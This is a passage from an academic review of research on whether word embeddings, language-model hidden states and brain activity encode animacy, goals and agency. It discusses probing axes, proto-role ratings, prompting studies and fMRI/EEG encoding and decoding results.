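The pointwise fit did badly on the same vectors and ratings, with a correlation of .10 for goals. The ranking fit shows that the GloVe vectors do contain information about goals, but a researcher who had tried only the pointwise fit might have concluded that they contain almost none. Matching individual ratings can't be the problem in itself, because ridge regression and partial least squares also do this and work well. Perhaps the pointwise fit needs a seed axis to guide it, or its settings, which Neu and colleagues carried over from the smaller data set, did not suit the new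 one.

### Applying the goals axis to verbs

Neu and colleagues fitted the axes only to nouns, but they also projected verbs onto them. Kim and colleagues (2024) had already asked people to rate how far each verb describes something "actively or intentionally done". If the goals axis captures something specific to goals, it should predict these ratings better than an axis for being alive or moving.

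The goals axis correlated with the ratings at .29, compared with .19 for both the thought axis and the axis for likeness to a person. The axes for being alive, reproduction and movement had no significant correlation. General animacy alone would not explain this pattern, so the result is some evidence that the goals axis measures something more specific. But a correlation of .29 accounts for only 8% of the variance.

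The ten verbs that score highest on the goals axis, which include *killed*, *abducted* and *acquitted*, suggest one reason. An abductor acts on a goal and the person abducted does not, but a static word vector for *abducted* can't distinguish between them. The axis may simply give high scores to verbs that often occur near words for people. On the movement axis, *killed* scores highest and *hates* is in the top ten. Some top-scoring words, such as *soldier* and *marshal*, probably score high because they are also nouns. Neu, Dillon and Erk's 2026 talk, *Evidence from property axes on the semantic correlates of split intransitivity*, leaves confirming that ratings of nouns carry over to other word classes for future work.

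Their main interest was in grammar. English speakers accept *the frozen lake* but not *the played child*, and linguists have long suspected that verbs for deliberate actions resist this construction. In a 2025 abstract, Neu and colleagues supported the link between agency and such grammatical behaviour with an axis built from seed words. With the rating-based axes, they asked which kind of agency matters, using people's judgements of how acceptable 138 verbs are in the construction. They measured how much each axis raised the log probability of held-out judgements:

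| Axis | Gain with GloVe vectors | Gain with vectors of words in context |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | 445 | 306 |
| Being alive | 214 | 215 |
| Thought | 196 | 178 |
| Likeness to a person | 184 | 96 |
| Reproduction | 149 | 178 |
| Goals | 74 | 102 |

The second column comes from the appendix to another talk, *Eight shades of animacy* (2026). With both kinds of vector, movement predicts the judgements best, and goals predict them poorly. Neu and colleagues conclude that the grammar of these verbs depends more on animacy in a broad sense than on goals.

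If all six axes recovered only general animacy, they should predict the judgements about equally well, and in the table they clearly don't. But this does not show that each axis measures the property it is named after. The movement axis ranks *hates* among the verbs with most movement, so it evidently also measures something else.

### Living things, people and artefacts

The simple distinction between animate and inanimate nouns is easy to recover from most word vectors. Chersoni and colleagues trained classifiers to make this distinction, using 658 nouns for training and 152 for testing. Skip-gram, GloVe and FastText vectors gave accuracies of .94 to .98. Answering "animate" every time would score .83, because 672 of the 810 nouns were animate. That would mean about 26 errors on the test nouns, compared with three to nine for the classifiers using these vectors. Three types of vector compressed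 from co-occurrence counts did much worse (.74 to .86), and two of them scored below .83, even though the same kinds of vector had predicted Binder and colleagues' attributes fairly well.

They repeated the task with nouns that were the direct object of a sentence and got accuracies of .99 with BERT and .96 with ELMo. To see what the classifiers relied on, they translated the vectors into predicted ratings on Binder and colleagues' 65 attributes and trained new classifiers on the ratings. The most important attributes for animacy were Face, Body, Human, Speech and Biomotion with FastText, and Face, Upper Limb, Scene, Complexity and Biomotion with BERT. Human, the attribute for intentions, plans and goals, is not among the top five for BERT, so a classifier can apparently recognise animate nouns well without giving much weight to intentions.

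Westbury analyzed the ratings of being alive and reached a very different conclusion, that word use does not strongly encode animacy. The study reduced word2vec vectors to 300 principal components and used half of the nouns to select the components that best predicted the ratings. The resulting model fitted a separate curve to each of four components and explained 12.5% of the variance in that half. In the other half, its predictions correlated with people's ratings at −.02.

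The poor result is more likely due to the probe than to the vectors. Neu and colleagues got .79 on nearly the same ratings, and skip-gram vectors, the type Westbury used, separate animate from inanimate nouns with at least 94% accuracy. Choosing four components out of 300 discards most of the information if a property is spread thinly over many of them. It also favours components that fit the training words by chance, particularly when the fit allows curves.

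Westbury's other model used each noun's similarity to the words *animal*, *bacteria*, *insect* and *plant*, and it explained 23.7% of the variance in the held-out half, a correlation of about .49. The category averages show where it went wrong:

| Category | Nouns | People's average rating (out of 100) | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals and birds | 96 | 96 | 89 |
| Other creatures | 33 | 94 | 90 |
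| Humans | 283 | 93 | 55 |
| Plants | 87 | 60 | 54 |
| Imaginary beings | 18 | 49 | 63 |
| Natural things, such as mud | 29 | 20 | 45 |
| Artefacts | 273 | 17 | 50 |

The model puts people barely above artefacts and well below other animals. This is an error, because people and animals are almost level in the ratings that the model was trained to predict. Westbury sees the result as a success because people also scored well below other animals in the older animacy ratings of 72 words. But those older ratings are uncertain, because published accounts of them conflict. Li (2025), in *Embedding derived animacy rankings offer insights into the sources of grammatical animacy*, reports scores above 95 for *giraffe* and *baby* in the same set, where Westbury reports about 50.

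Westbury claims more broadly that people judge animacy by family resemblance, meaning how closely a thing resembles typical animals and other clear cases. This would explain why viruses and amoebae get intermediate ratings even though the dictionary definition of animacy is yes-or-no. The claim is plausible, and it doesn't depend on the model's treatment of people.

The table can also be used to roughly estimate the category-mean baseline for being alive. The correlation between category averages and individual nouns' ratings is the standard deviation of the averages divided by that of the ratings. Weighted by the number of nouns, the category averages of people's ratings in the table have a standard deviation of 35 points. This is 2.1 or 2.5 points on the original scale from 1 to 7, depending on whether Westbury converted a rating of 1 to 0 or to 14. The nouns' ratings had a standard deviation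 of 2.62 in Félix and colleagues' British sample. The baseline's correlation with the ratings would therefore be between .81 and .94.

Neu and colleagues' axis for being alive, at .79, does no better than a noun's category alone. The axis may contain no information beyond the category, and it may not even recover the category completely. The same could be true of goals, but estimating the category baseline for goals requires each category's average goal rating.

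Li's study applied an axis to the hidden states of BERT and GPT-2, language models from 2018 and 2019. Li took about 50 nouns each for animals, humans and objects, averaged each noun's hidden states over up to 30 sentences, and subtracted the mean vector of the objects from that of the animals. This is the seed-word method with about 50 seeds at each end. In every layer of BERT, animals ranked highest, followed by humans and then objects. GPT-2 gave the same order in all layers but the last, although the difference between animals and humans was significant in only four layers.

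Only part of this ranking is evidence about animacy. The animals' average must be above the objects' average, because Li built the axis by subtracting the objects' average from the animals'. Even two groups of 50 random vectors, with 768 numbers per vector as in these models, would lie more than five standard deviations apart along an axis built this way. The position of humans is more informative, because no human nouns were used to build the axis. Humans ranked above objects, which shows that a direction learned from animals extends to humans.

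Li also argues that the models resemble people in ranking animals above humans in animacy. But an axis from objects to animals presumably reflects fur, habitats and hunting as well as life, and a teacher would score low on those first three. Westbury's model, which also measures similarity to words like *animal* and *insect*, has the same bias. Building the axis from humans and objects instead would test this. If humans then ranked above animals, the order would depend on the words used to build the axis rather than on how animate the models represent each group to be.

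The pronouns in Li's study are hard to interpret for a similar reason. In many layers, nouns for humans ranked significantly above pronouns, even though *I* and *she* nearly always refer to people. The axis was made entirely from nouns, so it may partly measure how noun-like a word is. Some differences within categories also seem unrelated to animacy. In GPT-2, for example, *pond* scored higher than *ponds*. Li does not report a correlation with people's ratings of individual words, so the study shows only that the models separate broad groups.

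### Objects that come to life in a story

A peanut is normally inanimate, but in a story it can fall in love. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023), in *When Language Models Fall in Love*, tested whether language models adjust to such stories. They measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the next word, in ten models from the GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA families with up to 30 billion parameters. They compared the results with earlier human experiments on the N400, a brain response that is stronger when a word doesn't fit its context.

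In one set of 60 stories, a nurse talks to either a sailor or an oar that has been in a boating accident. People's N400 was much stronger for the oar at its first mention, but the difference had disappeared by the third. The models' surprisal also fell steeply after the first mention, but at the third it was still significantly higher for the oar than for the sailor in all but some of the largest models.

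Repetition alone could explain much of this fall, because language models readily copy words that have already appeared. Hanna and colleagues therefore also used stories that end with a new adjective. After a story about a diamond that tells a girl strange things, all the models gave *foolish* a higher probability than *valuable* as a description of the diamond, whereas the order was reversed without the story.

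The story might still make *foolish* likely whatever the main character is. To reduce the influence of context, Hanna and colleagues wrote 10,000 sentence openings with a single clue, such as "The chair spoke and began to". Let O be a model's probabilities for the next word after this opening, I those after "The chair began to", and A those after an opening with a human, such as "The woman began to". They measured how far O is from A with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

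D(A‖O) = Σ A(word) · log(A(word) / O(word))

In every model, O was closer to A than I was, so the added verb made the continuations more like those for a human. In the OPT models, and less clearly in the LLaMA models, O was even closer to A than to I. Verbs for mental or social activities had a somewhat larger effect than verbs for physical ones. After a kilt *commented*, for example, likely continuations included *walk* and *laugh*. But the effect was far from reliable. After a telephone *sighed*, the most likely continuation was still *ring*.

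Even this test does not quite isolate how the model treats the chair, because a model that ignored the noun and continued from *spoke and began to* would also give more human-like continuations. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments measure behaviour and can't show how the models produce it. They also cite a simple model by Michaelov and colleagues that relies on the context and ignores the inanimate character.

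A probe on static word vectors would miss all such changes, because it would give *peanut* the same goal rating in a recipe as in a love story. One could fit a goals axis to the hidden states of nouns in ordinary sentences, then apply it to *peanut* at several points in the story. If the peanut's position on the axis rose as it acquired plans in the story, and rose less when another character had the plans, the axis would be tracking the agency of that particular peanut and not just the usual agency of peanuts.

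### Testing for goals within a category

None of these studies shows that goals are recoverable apart from general animacy. The verbs are the best evidence that they might be, but the correlation is weak and crosses from one word class to another. A more direct test would use the 283 nouns for humans in Westbury's count. All of them name living beings that can think and move, so much of what the six scales have in common should vary little among them.

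The test would be to fit a goals axis to four fifths of these nouns, predict the goal ratings of the rest, and compare the correlation with the noise ceiling for people alone. The test would also involve checking whether axes fitted to the other five scales predict the goal ratings just as well. *Governor* is among the ten highest of the 1,200 nouns for goals but not for likeness to a person, and the reverse is true of *boyfriend*. A goals axis should therefore rank *governor* above *boyfriend*, and an axis for likeness to a person should rank them the other way round.

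To use all 1,200 nouns, the researcher can instead predict each noun's goal rating from its ratings on the other five scales and train the probe on the residuals. Suppose the other scales account for 85% of the variance in goal ratings and disagreement among raters for 2%. The remaining 13% is specific to goals, so the highest possible correlation with the residuals is about √(.13/.15) = .93. The correlation of .80 with the full ratings would be possible even if the correlation with the residuals were zero.

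The 283 nouns are enough to detect even a modest correlation. Chance correlations would have a standard deviation of about .06, so a correlation of .20 would be more than three standard deviations from zero. If it also exceeded the correlations for the other axes, it would be better evidence that word vectors encode goals than the .80 correlation for the whole list.

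## Agency of participants in a sentence

*John* would get the same score on a goals axis in *John pushed Mary*, where he acts, and *Mary pushed John*, where he doesn't, even if the axis ranked people perfectly. White and colleagues collected proto-role ratings for participants in particular sentences, which researchers can use to test whether vectors reflect agency in this narrower sense.

### Static vectors of verbs

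In *Investigating Dowty's proto-roles with embeddings*, Lebani and Lenci (2021) tested how well the verb alone predicts ratings of its participants. They averaged the ratings separately for subjects, objects and the subjects of passive sentences, which gave 41 ratings for each of 156 verbs. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, the subject of *kill* scores .88 for volition and the object .04. They used partial least squares to predict the 41 ratings from the verb's static vector, testing on a tenth of the verbs at a time.

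The best of twelve types of vector gave an average correlation of .72 per verb and .31 per property. Random vectors gave .63 per verb but only .04 per property. Their per-verb correlation was high because subjects tend to have more volition and awareness than objects, whatever the verb. Volition, awareness and sentience were among the subject's best-predicted properties.

Lebani and Lenci also applied such probes to new verbs. The predicted volition, awareness and sentience of the subject were significantly higher for verbs like *resign*, *shout* and *swim* than for verbs like *happen*, *occur* and *vary*. This could be simply because people resign and events happen. Verbs of emotion are a harder test, because the person who has the feeling is the subject in *Mary adores the song* but the object in *The joke amused Mary*. For verbs like *amuse*, the probe predicted more sentience for the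 object and less for the subject than it did for verbs like *adore*. A rule that subjects are sentient would not produce this result, so the vectors must encode something about the roles that go with each verb. But the static vector for *broke* is the same whether John or the window is the subject.

### Hidden states of verbs

Proietti, Lebani and Lenci (2022), in *Does BERT Recognize an Agent?*, first averaged BERT's hidden states for each verb over its sentences. The correlation per property was .39, somewhat better than with static vectors. For subjects, it was .53 for sentience, .49 for volition and .47 for awareness. Instigation was not among the four best-predicted properties, so its correlation was presumably below the fourth-highest, .43.

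They then used the verb's hidden state in each sentence to predict the ratings of its subject or object in that sentence. The average correlation per property was .43 for 1,972 subjects and .38 for 797 objects.

Disagreement among raters probably explains only part of the shortfall. Even if the noise in individual ratings had three times the variance of the true ratings, the noise ceiling with two raters would be .63. The scores may even overstate what BERT encodes about the sentence. The researchers tested on a tenth of the occurrences at a time, but they don't mention keeping all sentences with the same verb in the same tenth, so the probe may have done well partly by recognising verbs.

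In 2024, Proietti and colleagues applied the same method to four models. BERT and DistilBERT are encoders. GPT2-XL and Pythia-70M are decoders, which compute a word's vector using only the text up to that word. The correlations per property were:

| Model | Parameters | Subjects | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (large) | 336 million | .43 | .38 |
| DistilBERT | 60 million | .44 | .38 |
| GPT2-XL | 1.5 billion | .41 | .26 |
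| Pythia-70M | 70 million | .40 | .21 |

Larger models did not necessarily score higher. GPT2-XL has about 21 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M, but its score for subjects was only .01 higher, and the smaller DistilBERT did as well as BERT. The type of model mattered more, especially for objects. In English, the object usually follows the verb, so a decoder computes the verb's vector before it processes the object. Its predictions for objects therefore rely only on the verb and the words before it.

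Among single properties, the probes predicted awareness well with all four models, but volition and instigation well only with BERT. This is puzzling because people's ratings of awareness and volition are nearly interchangeable for subjects, so a vector that predicts one should predict the other about as well. In a sample of eleven verbs that Lebani and Lenci print, the average ratings for the two properties never differ by more than .1. Proietti and colleagues had converted the ratings into new components to reduce noise, so perhaps some components ended up with the wrong labels.

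### From "John broke the window" to "The window broke"

Verbs like *break*, *bake* and *melt* allow the causative alternation, in which the object of a transitive sentence (*Jennifer baked the potatoes*) becomes the subject of an intransitive one (*The potatoes baked*). The verb stays the same, but the intransitive subject should have less agency. A probe therefore cannot score well on these pairs just by recognising the verb or by giving every subject the same ratings.

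Proietti and colleagues trained a probe on the subjects of transitive verbs and applied it to 50 such pairs. In the 2022 study, BERT's vectors gave the transitive subject more agency in 35 pairs, compared with the 25 expected from guessing. In the 2024 study, predicted awareness averaged .24 higher for transitive subjects with BERT, .21 higher with DistilBERT and GPT2-XL, and .16 higher with Pythia-70M, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1.

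The predicted agency usually falls, but the noun may be the reason. Jennifer is a person and potatoes are not, so a probe that detected only whether the subject is animate would get this pair right. The decoders' results show that this is a serious possibility. GPT2-XL's vector for *baked* depends only on the words up to the verb, *Jennifer baked* or *The potatoes baked*, and not on whether an object follows. Its gap of .21 must therefore come from the subject and any other words before the verb, yet it is as large as the gap for DistilBERT, which has access to the object.

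BERT's errors suggest the same thing. In six of the 15 pairs it got wrong, the subject of the intransitive sentence was more animate than that of the transitive one. These six may not be errors. For example, in theory the noise in *The noise awakened John* is more of an agent than John in *John awakened*, because it causes something, but people would surely rate John as more sentient. Proietti and colleagues judged the predictions against the theory, not against human ratings of the 100 sentences.

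### How much the sentence adds

Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, measured directly how much context improves the prediction of proto-role properties. Their method, edge probing, gives a probe the vectors of both the verb and the participant. The probe then answers yes or no for each property, such as awareness. They compared hidden states with the models' context-free word vectors, and did the same for the traditional task of labelling each participant's role. The F-scores for the large BERT were:

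| Task | Word vectors | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Core roles, such as agent and patient | 76.3 | 94.6 |
| Properties rated by Reisinger and colleagues | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Properties rated by White and colleagues | 81.6 | 84.1 |

Context adds 18 points for core roles but only 2.5 for White and colleagues' properties. Tenney and colleagues conclude that the models capture such properties only weakly, but the small gain has other possible explanations. Disagreement among the raters limits the score here too. The F-score also pools all the properties, including easy ones such as whether the participant existed before the event. And in ordinary text, a probe can usually predict a property with little context, such as that a senator who endorses something is aware of it.

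A comparison with word vectors also cannot show how much of the gain comes from training. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (2023) argues that a model that really encodes such knowledge should do much better than the same architecture with random weights. Tenney and colleagues compared ELMo with a version that had random weights, and the learned weights accounted for over 70% of the improvement across all their tasks.

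Their probe was a small neural network, so the scores don't show that a linear model could recover the same information. *A Matter of Framing* (2020) extends edge probing to ratings by fitting a linear regression instead.

### Asking a model who the agent is

Tjuatja, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Syntax and Semantics Meet in the "Middle"*, used prompts instead of probes. They gave a model four labelled examples and compared the probabilities of *agent* and *patient* as the next label. Their sentences use verbs that take either kind of subject without an object. An author does the writing in *This author writes easily*, but a paper does not in *This paper writes easily*. The best model by far was OpenAI's text-davinci-003:

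| Test | Example | What decides the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun alone | *author* | Noun | .94 correlation with human ratings |
| No object | *This paper writes easily* | Noun | 91% correct |
| Object, noun first | *This paper writes something easily* | Position | 99% correct |
| Object, noun last | *Something writes this author easily* | Position | 99% correct |

The correlation of .94 is close to the .97 correlation between the ratings of two halves of the human raters. The human ratings correlate at only .76 with how often a noun occurs as a subject rather than an object in a large corpus, so the model's answers reflect more than this count.

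A model that relied only on the noun would fail the tests with an object, and one that relied only on position would fail the test without an object. Passing all the tests is therefore better evidence of sensitivity to roles than the causative alternation provides. But a model could still pass with a fairly simple rule, using position if the sentence contains *something* and the noun otherwise. All the sentences are active, so the subject is always the agent when there is an object.

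The noun also influenced the errors. In sentences without an object, nearly all errors were patients labelled as agents, and almost half involved vehicles, as in *This car drives nicely*. Human raters also put most vehicles near the middle of the scale.

Larger models did not reliably do better here either. The correlation for nouns alone was .65 for the smallest GPT-2 and .36 for the largest. A low score doesn't show that a model's hidden states lack information about agency, because the score also depends on whether the model can learn the labelling task from the four examples in the prompt.

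### Sentences that differ only in who acts

In ordinary text, a participant's role is hard to separate from its animacy and its position in the sentence. Fukumura (2026), in *Mapping Concepts Onto Linguistic Structure*, reviews evidence that speakers of many languages prefer to make people and animals the subject. Even English passives are more frequent when the subject is animate. A probe trained on such text can therefore predict agency from animacy or from position, and its results on typical sentences don't show which it uses.

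Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, removed these clues by using events in which either participant could plausibly act. They started with 94 sentences like *The lawyer saved the author* and compared each with two variants:

- *The author was saved by the lawyer* has the same roles but a different grammatical form.
- *The author saved the lawyer* has the same form but the opposite roles.

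If roles affect a model's sentence vectors more than form does, the original should be closer to the first variant. In BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, similarity depended on form rather than roles, unlike people's judgements of how similar the sentences are. Overall similarity can miss a property that affects only a small part of the vector, but the researchers also found little evidence of roles in any subset of the hidden units. Some attention heads, the components that control how much the vector at one word draws on the other words, reliably distinguished the roles whatever the grammar. The models can therefore distinguish who did what, but this information has little influence on the vectors that summarise the sentence.

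Shortcuts therefore probably account for much of the proto-role scores on ordinary text. The evidence is weaker for the models of 2026, because the newest models in these comparisons, Llama 2 and Persimmon, date from 2023.

### Holding the shortcuts fixed

A probe for volition could be tested in a similar way, with the same two animals in four sentences. Suppose that its prediction for the tiger is a sum of contributions from the noun (n), the verb (v), being the subject (s) and being the agent (a):

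| Sentence | Prediction for the tiger |
|---|---|
| *The tiger punched the panther* | n + v + s + a |
| *The panther punched the tiger* | n + v |
| *The panther was punched by the tiger* | n + v + a |
| *The tiger was punched by the panther* | n + v + s |

When the tiger is the agent, the prediction rises by a + s in the active sentences and by a − s in the passive ones. The average of these differences is a, the contribution of agency separate from the noun, the verb and the position. For example, if the differences were .30 and −.10, a would be .10 and s would be .20, so position would matter twice as much as agency. With a decoder, the vector has to come from the end of the sentence, after the model has processed both participants.

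Even this test can't separate volition from instigation, because the tiger that throws the punch has both. Instruments as subjects can. In *The key opened the door*, the key causes the opening but doesn't choose it. Suozzi, Lebani and Maggiolini (2025), in *What Makes an Agent an Agent?*, asked 93 Italian speakers to rate participants in 39 pairs of sentences like *The fisherman caught the fish with a net* and *The net caught the fish*. The average ratings, from 0 to 100, were:

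| Participant | Chose to be involved | Was aware | Caused a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person as subject (*the fisherman*) | 81 | 85 | 85 |
| Instrument as subject (*the net*) | 9 | 9 | 82 |
| Instrument after "with" (*with a net*) | 10 | 12 | 67 |

When the net replaces the fisherman as subject, volition and awareness collapse while causing a change hardly moves. A probe that detected only animacy would predict a fall in all three, and one that detected only position would predict no fall at all. Getting both the large drop and the small one right would show that the vectors distinguish causing an event from choosing it. (The difference between 82 and 67 is less reliable as a measure of position, because different people rated the instruments after "with", and the question about causing a change had a slightly different wording.)

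The choice of verb also matters. Suozzi and colleagues point out that in Italian, as in English, poison can kill someone but cannot murder them. Because *murder* implies intent, a probe could predict volition from the verb alone. Verbs like *kill*, *open* and *break* don't indicate whether the subject acted intentionally.

Comparing agents with instruments still doesn't separate volition from animacy, since the fisherman is a person and the net is not. Separating them requires sentences in which the same person causes the same event, once on purpose and once by accident, as in *John took aim and broke the window* and *John tripped and broke the window*. The noun, its position, the verb and the instigation are the same in both. The test should also use many different descriptions of accidents, none of which appeared in training, so that the probe can't succeed just by recognising *tripped*.

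## Predicting and decoding brain activity with experiential attributes

Researchers can fit the same kind of weighted sum to recordings of the brain. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in tens of thousands of small cubes of tissue called voxels. These changes follow neural activity by a few seconds. Scanning a person who is reading *physician* therefore produces another long list of numbers for the word, which researchers can relate to human ratings much as they do a word vector.

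Tom Mitchell and colleagues started this line of research in 2008. They described each of 60 concrete nouns by how often it occurs with 25 verbs, such as *see*, *eat*, *push* and *fear*, in a huge collection of web text. For each of nine people, they used 58 of the nouns to fit each voxel's activity as a weighted sum of the 25 numbers, then predicted the brain images for the other two nouns. They counted a prediction as correct if the two predicted images matched the real images better when paired with the correct nouns than when swapped. This happened for 77% of pairs, while chance would give 50%.

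Categories alone could produce a score like this. The nouns came from twelve categories with five nouns each, so 93% of all pairs combine nouns from different categories. A model with only category information would get all those pairs right and half of the rest, for a score of 97%. None of the categories consisted of people, so the nouns were also a poor test of agency. In *A Neurosemantic Theory of Concrete Noun Representation*, Just, Cherkassky and colleagues (2010) looked for the main dimensions in the brain activity itself and found three for names of physical objects, which they called manipulation, shelter and eating. Agency isn't among them, but it was unlikely to appear in responses to such nouns.

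### Encoding, decoding and comparing distances

Mitchell and colleagues used an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from a word's properties. A decoding model predicts those properties from brain activity. It is a probe whose input is the activity of voxels instead of the numbers in a word vector.

Sassenhagen and Fiebach (2020), in *Traces of Meaning Itself*, used both designs with electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp many times a second. Their English data were the responses to 960 nouns, averaged over 75 readers. Ridge regression on FastText vectors predicted the responses to nouns outside the training set, especially between 300 and 500 milliseconds after the word appeared. FastText predicted them better than WordNet, a hand-compiled taxonomy of words. They also decoded several dimensions of meaning from the recordings.

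Representational similarity analysis fits no weights at all. The researcher computes how far apart each pair of words is in brain activity, usually as 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns, and how far apart the same words are in their ratings or vectors. The score is the correlation between the two tables of distances. With 300 words, each table has 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 distances. Here is an invented example with three words:

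| Pair | Distance in ratings | Distance in brain activity |
|---|---|---|
| physician, squirrel | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| squirrel, pebble | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| physician, pebble | 0.9 | 0.97 |

The distances have very different sizes, but both columns put the pairs in the same order, so Spearman's correlation is 1.

The method has no weights to overfit, but all the attributes contribute to each distance at once, so a good match doesn't show which of them is responsible. This is a drawback for questions about agency. The method can also miss information that a probe would find. Anderson, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *An Integrated Neural Decoder of Linguistic and Experiential Meaning*, compared the similarities of 242 words in GloVe vectors and in Binder's 65 attributes and found a correlation of only .2. Yet Chersoni and colleagues predicted the individual attributes from GloVe vectors with an average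 correlation of .69. The vectors evidently contain a lot of information about the attributes that has little influence on the distances between them.

### From five attributes to 48

Ratings can replace Mitchell's verb counts. In *Predicting brain activation patterns associated with individual lexical concepts* (2015), people rated how relevant sound, colour, visual motion, shape and manipulation are to the meanings of 820 words. An encoding model with these five attributes predicted other people's brain activity for 80 new words better than chance. It worked for concrete words but not for abstract ones, which is unsurprising because all five attributes are sensory or motor.

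Text vectors might have predicted the activity just as well, because words for similar experiences also occur in similar contexts. Fernandino, Conant and colleagues (2021), in *Decoding the Information Structure Underlying the Neural Representation of Concepts*, therefore compared several accounts of meaning on the same brain data. Their participants read nouns and rated how often they encountered each thing in daily life. Eight people did this for 300 nouns of many kinds, and 36 others did it for 320 nouns, half of them objects and half events. The researchers computed distances between the nouns in six ways:

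- from 48 of Binder's attributes
- from eight attributes for the senses and for actions of the hands, feet and mouth
- from WordNet
- from a set of categories made for these nouns
- from word2vec vectors
- from GloVe vectors

All six sets of distances are related to one another, so they used partial correlations. For brain distances b, experiential distances e and text distances t, the correlation between b and e after controlling for t is

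r(b,e | t) = [r(b,e) − r(b,t) · r(e,t)] / √[(1 − r(b,t)²)(1 − r(e,t)²)]

Suppose that brain distances correlate at .15 with experiential distances and at .08 with text distances, and that experiential and text distances correlate at .50 with each other. The partial correlation with brain distances is then .13 for experiential distances, controlling for text, and .01 for text distances, controlling for experience. On their own, text distances would predict brain activity, but only because they resemble the experiential distances.

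Fernandino and colleagues found this pattern in both groups. They pooled the voxels that had responded most consistently in 120 earlier studies of word meaning, a network spread over the frontal, temporal and parietal lobes. Of the six sets of distances, only the one based on the 48 attributes still predicted the brain distances after the researchers controlled for the other five. The categories did not, even though for the first group the researchers had tried 18 versions and kept the one that best fitted the brain data. The attributes must therefore predict differences in activity that these categories miss. When the researchers analysed the event nouns separately, however, GloVe distances still correlated weakly but significantly with the brain distances after they controlled for the 48 attributes.

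These effects are small in absolute terms. *The Primacy of Experience in Language Processing* (Fernandino and Conant, 2023) reports that the 48 attributes accounted for everything that word2vec and GloVe explained, plus another 17% of the explainable variance. But little variance is explainable, because one person's brain distances are mostly noise. A conservative estimate of the noise ceiling, averaged over brain regions, was a correlation of .14 for objects and .17 for events. The additional 17% would therefore be less than 1% of all the variance in one person's distances.

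In the first version of the paper, Fernandino, Tong and colleagues concluded that the brain encodes concepts "primarily" as information about features of experience. In the abstract of a January 2022 revision, they wrote that concepts rest "at least in part" on such information. The second wording fits the evidence better, since word2vec and GloVe do not contain everything people could learn from text.

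For agency, the choice of attributes matters more than the overall result. The 48 attributes cover perception, movement, space, time, causes and value. Going by that description, they leave out Binder's social attributes, including Human, the only one that covers intentions and goals. The attributes for faces, bodies and speech presumably remain, because they count as perceptual. So the model that best predicts brain activity appears to include no direct rating of agency.

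In *Concept-Level Semantic Representations Remain Decodable in Chronic Post-Stroke Aphasia*, Swiderski, Bohland and colleagues (2026) found the same ranking of models with different people and a different task. Eight healthy adults and six people with aphasia, a loss of language after a stroke, looked at 57 pictures and silently listed features of each thing. In both groups, the 48 attributes matched brain activity better than WordNet, word2vec or GloVe did. Viewing pictures and listing features probably favour experiential attributes, though, because both direct attention to what a thing looks like and what people do with it.

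### Where text adds something of its own

Anderson and colleagues used brain images of 14 people reading 240 short sentences, such as *The council read the agreement*. They represented each sentence by adding the vectors of its content words, once with all 65 attributes and once with GloVe. They chose GloVe because it had given the best results in Pereira, Lou and colleagues (2018), *Toward a universal decoder of linguistic meaning from brain activation*.

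To test their decoder, they held out two sentences at a time and removed every training sentence that shared a content word with either, which left about 218 training sentences. They represented each held-out brain image by its similarity to the brain images of the training sentences, and each held-out sentence by its similarity to the training sentences in attributes or GloVe vectors. They then matched the two images to the two sentences, much as Mitchell and colleagues had done.

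The attributes and GloVe did about equally well, and combining them did significantly better than using either alone. The improvement was clearest in the upper part of the left temporal lobe and in part of the left inferior frontal gyrus. Averaging the decoder's decisions over people also raised accuracy a great deal, in one comparison from an average of .77 for individuals to .97 for the group.

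To measure how much the two sources overlap, Anderson and colleagues also predicted the brain similarities by regression, from each source separately and from both. As in conditional probing, the part that only one source explains is the R² for both together minus the R² for the other source alone. The part that they share is

R²(text) + R²(attributes) − R²(both)

Anderson and colleagues found that text and attributes shared roughly half of the explained variance, while 40% came only from the attributes and 10% only from text. An invented example with about these proportions would have text explaining .06 of the variance, attributes .09 and both together .10. Then .05 would be shared, .04 would belong to the attributes alone and .01 to text alone.

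GloVe helped most with sentences that contained an abstract word, although the correlation between abstractness and the improvement was only about .08 in the average participant. The attributes may have helped more with concrete sentences, but this effect was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

Neither source can represent who does what in a sentence, because summing word vectors gives the same result in any order. *The lawyer saved the author* and *The author saved the lawyer* would get identical vectors. High decoding accuracy for sentences therefore provides no evidence about the agency of the participants a sentence describes, even when the attributes include Human.

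Carota, Nili and colleagues (2023), in *Experientially-grounded and distributional semantic vectors uncover dissociable representations of conceptual categories*, found that the model that best matches brain activity depends on the brain region and the kind of word. They scanned the brains of 23 people silently reading 96 words, half naming actions and half naming animals, foods or tools, while watching for misspellings. GloVe distances matched activity in the left inferior frontal and anterior temporal cortex. Experiential ratings, alone or averaged with GloVe, matched activity in a motor region and further back in the temporal lobe. For action words, both GloVe and the ratings matched activity in left frontal and temporal areas. For object words, only the models with experiential ratings matched activity in the left fusiform and angular gyri.

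Word2vec and GloVe are also old models. In 2025, Anna Bavaresco and Raquel Fernández compared language models with vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. The word vectors of the language-only models contained more information about the experiential attributes and matched fMRI responses better, even though one would expect images to supply some of the experience that text lacks. They also contained more information that was relevant to brain activity but absent from the attributes.

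### Why the results differ

The studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions do. Fernandino and colleagues ran their partial correlations on one large pooled network. If text vectors predict something extra only in the anterior temporal cortex, activity elsewhere in the network could hide it. They also analysed smaller regions and found none in which a text model did significantly better than the 48 attributes. But that comparison would miss a text model that did worse overall in a region and still predicted something the attributes did not.

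Most of the evidence that text adds something comes from sentences with abstract words, from words for actions and from nouns for events, while the attributes are strongest for objects. This fits the idea that people learn about agreements and negotiations largely through language. Abstract words may still be linked to experience. *Indirect experiential grounding* measured how similar abstract scientific concepts were in the properties that people listed for them. These similarities matched activity in several brain areas, and two thirds of the matching voxels were in areas that a separate visual task had also activated.

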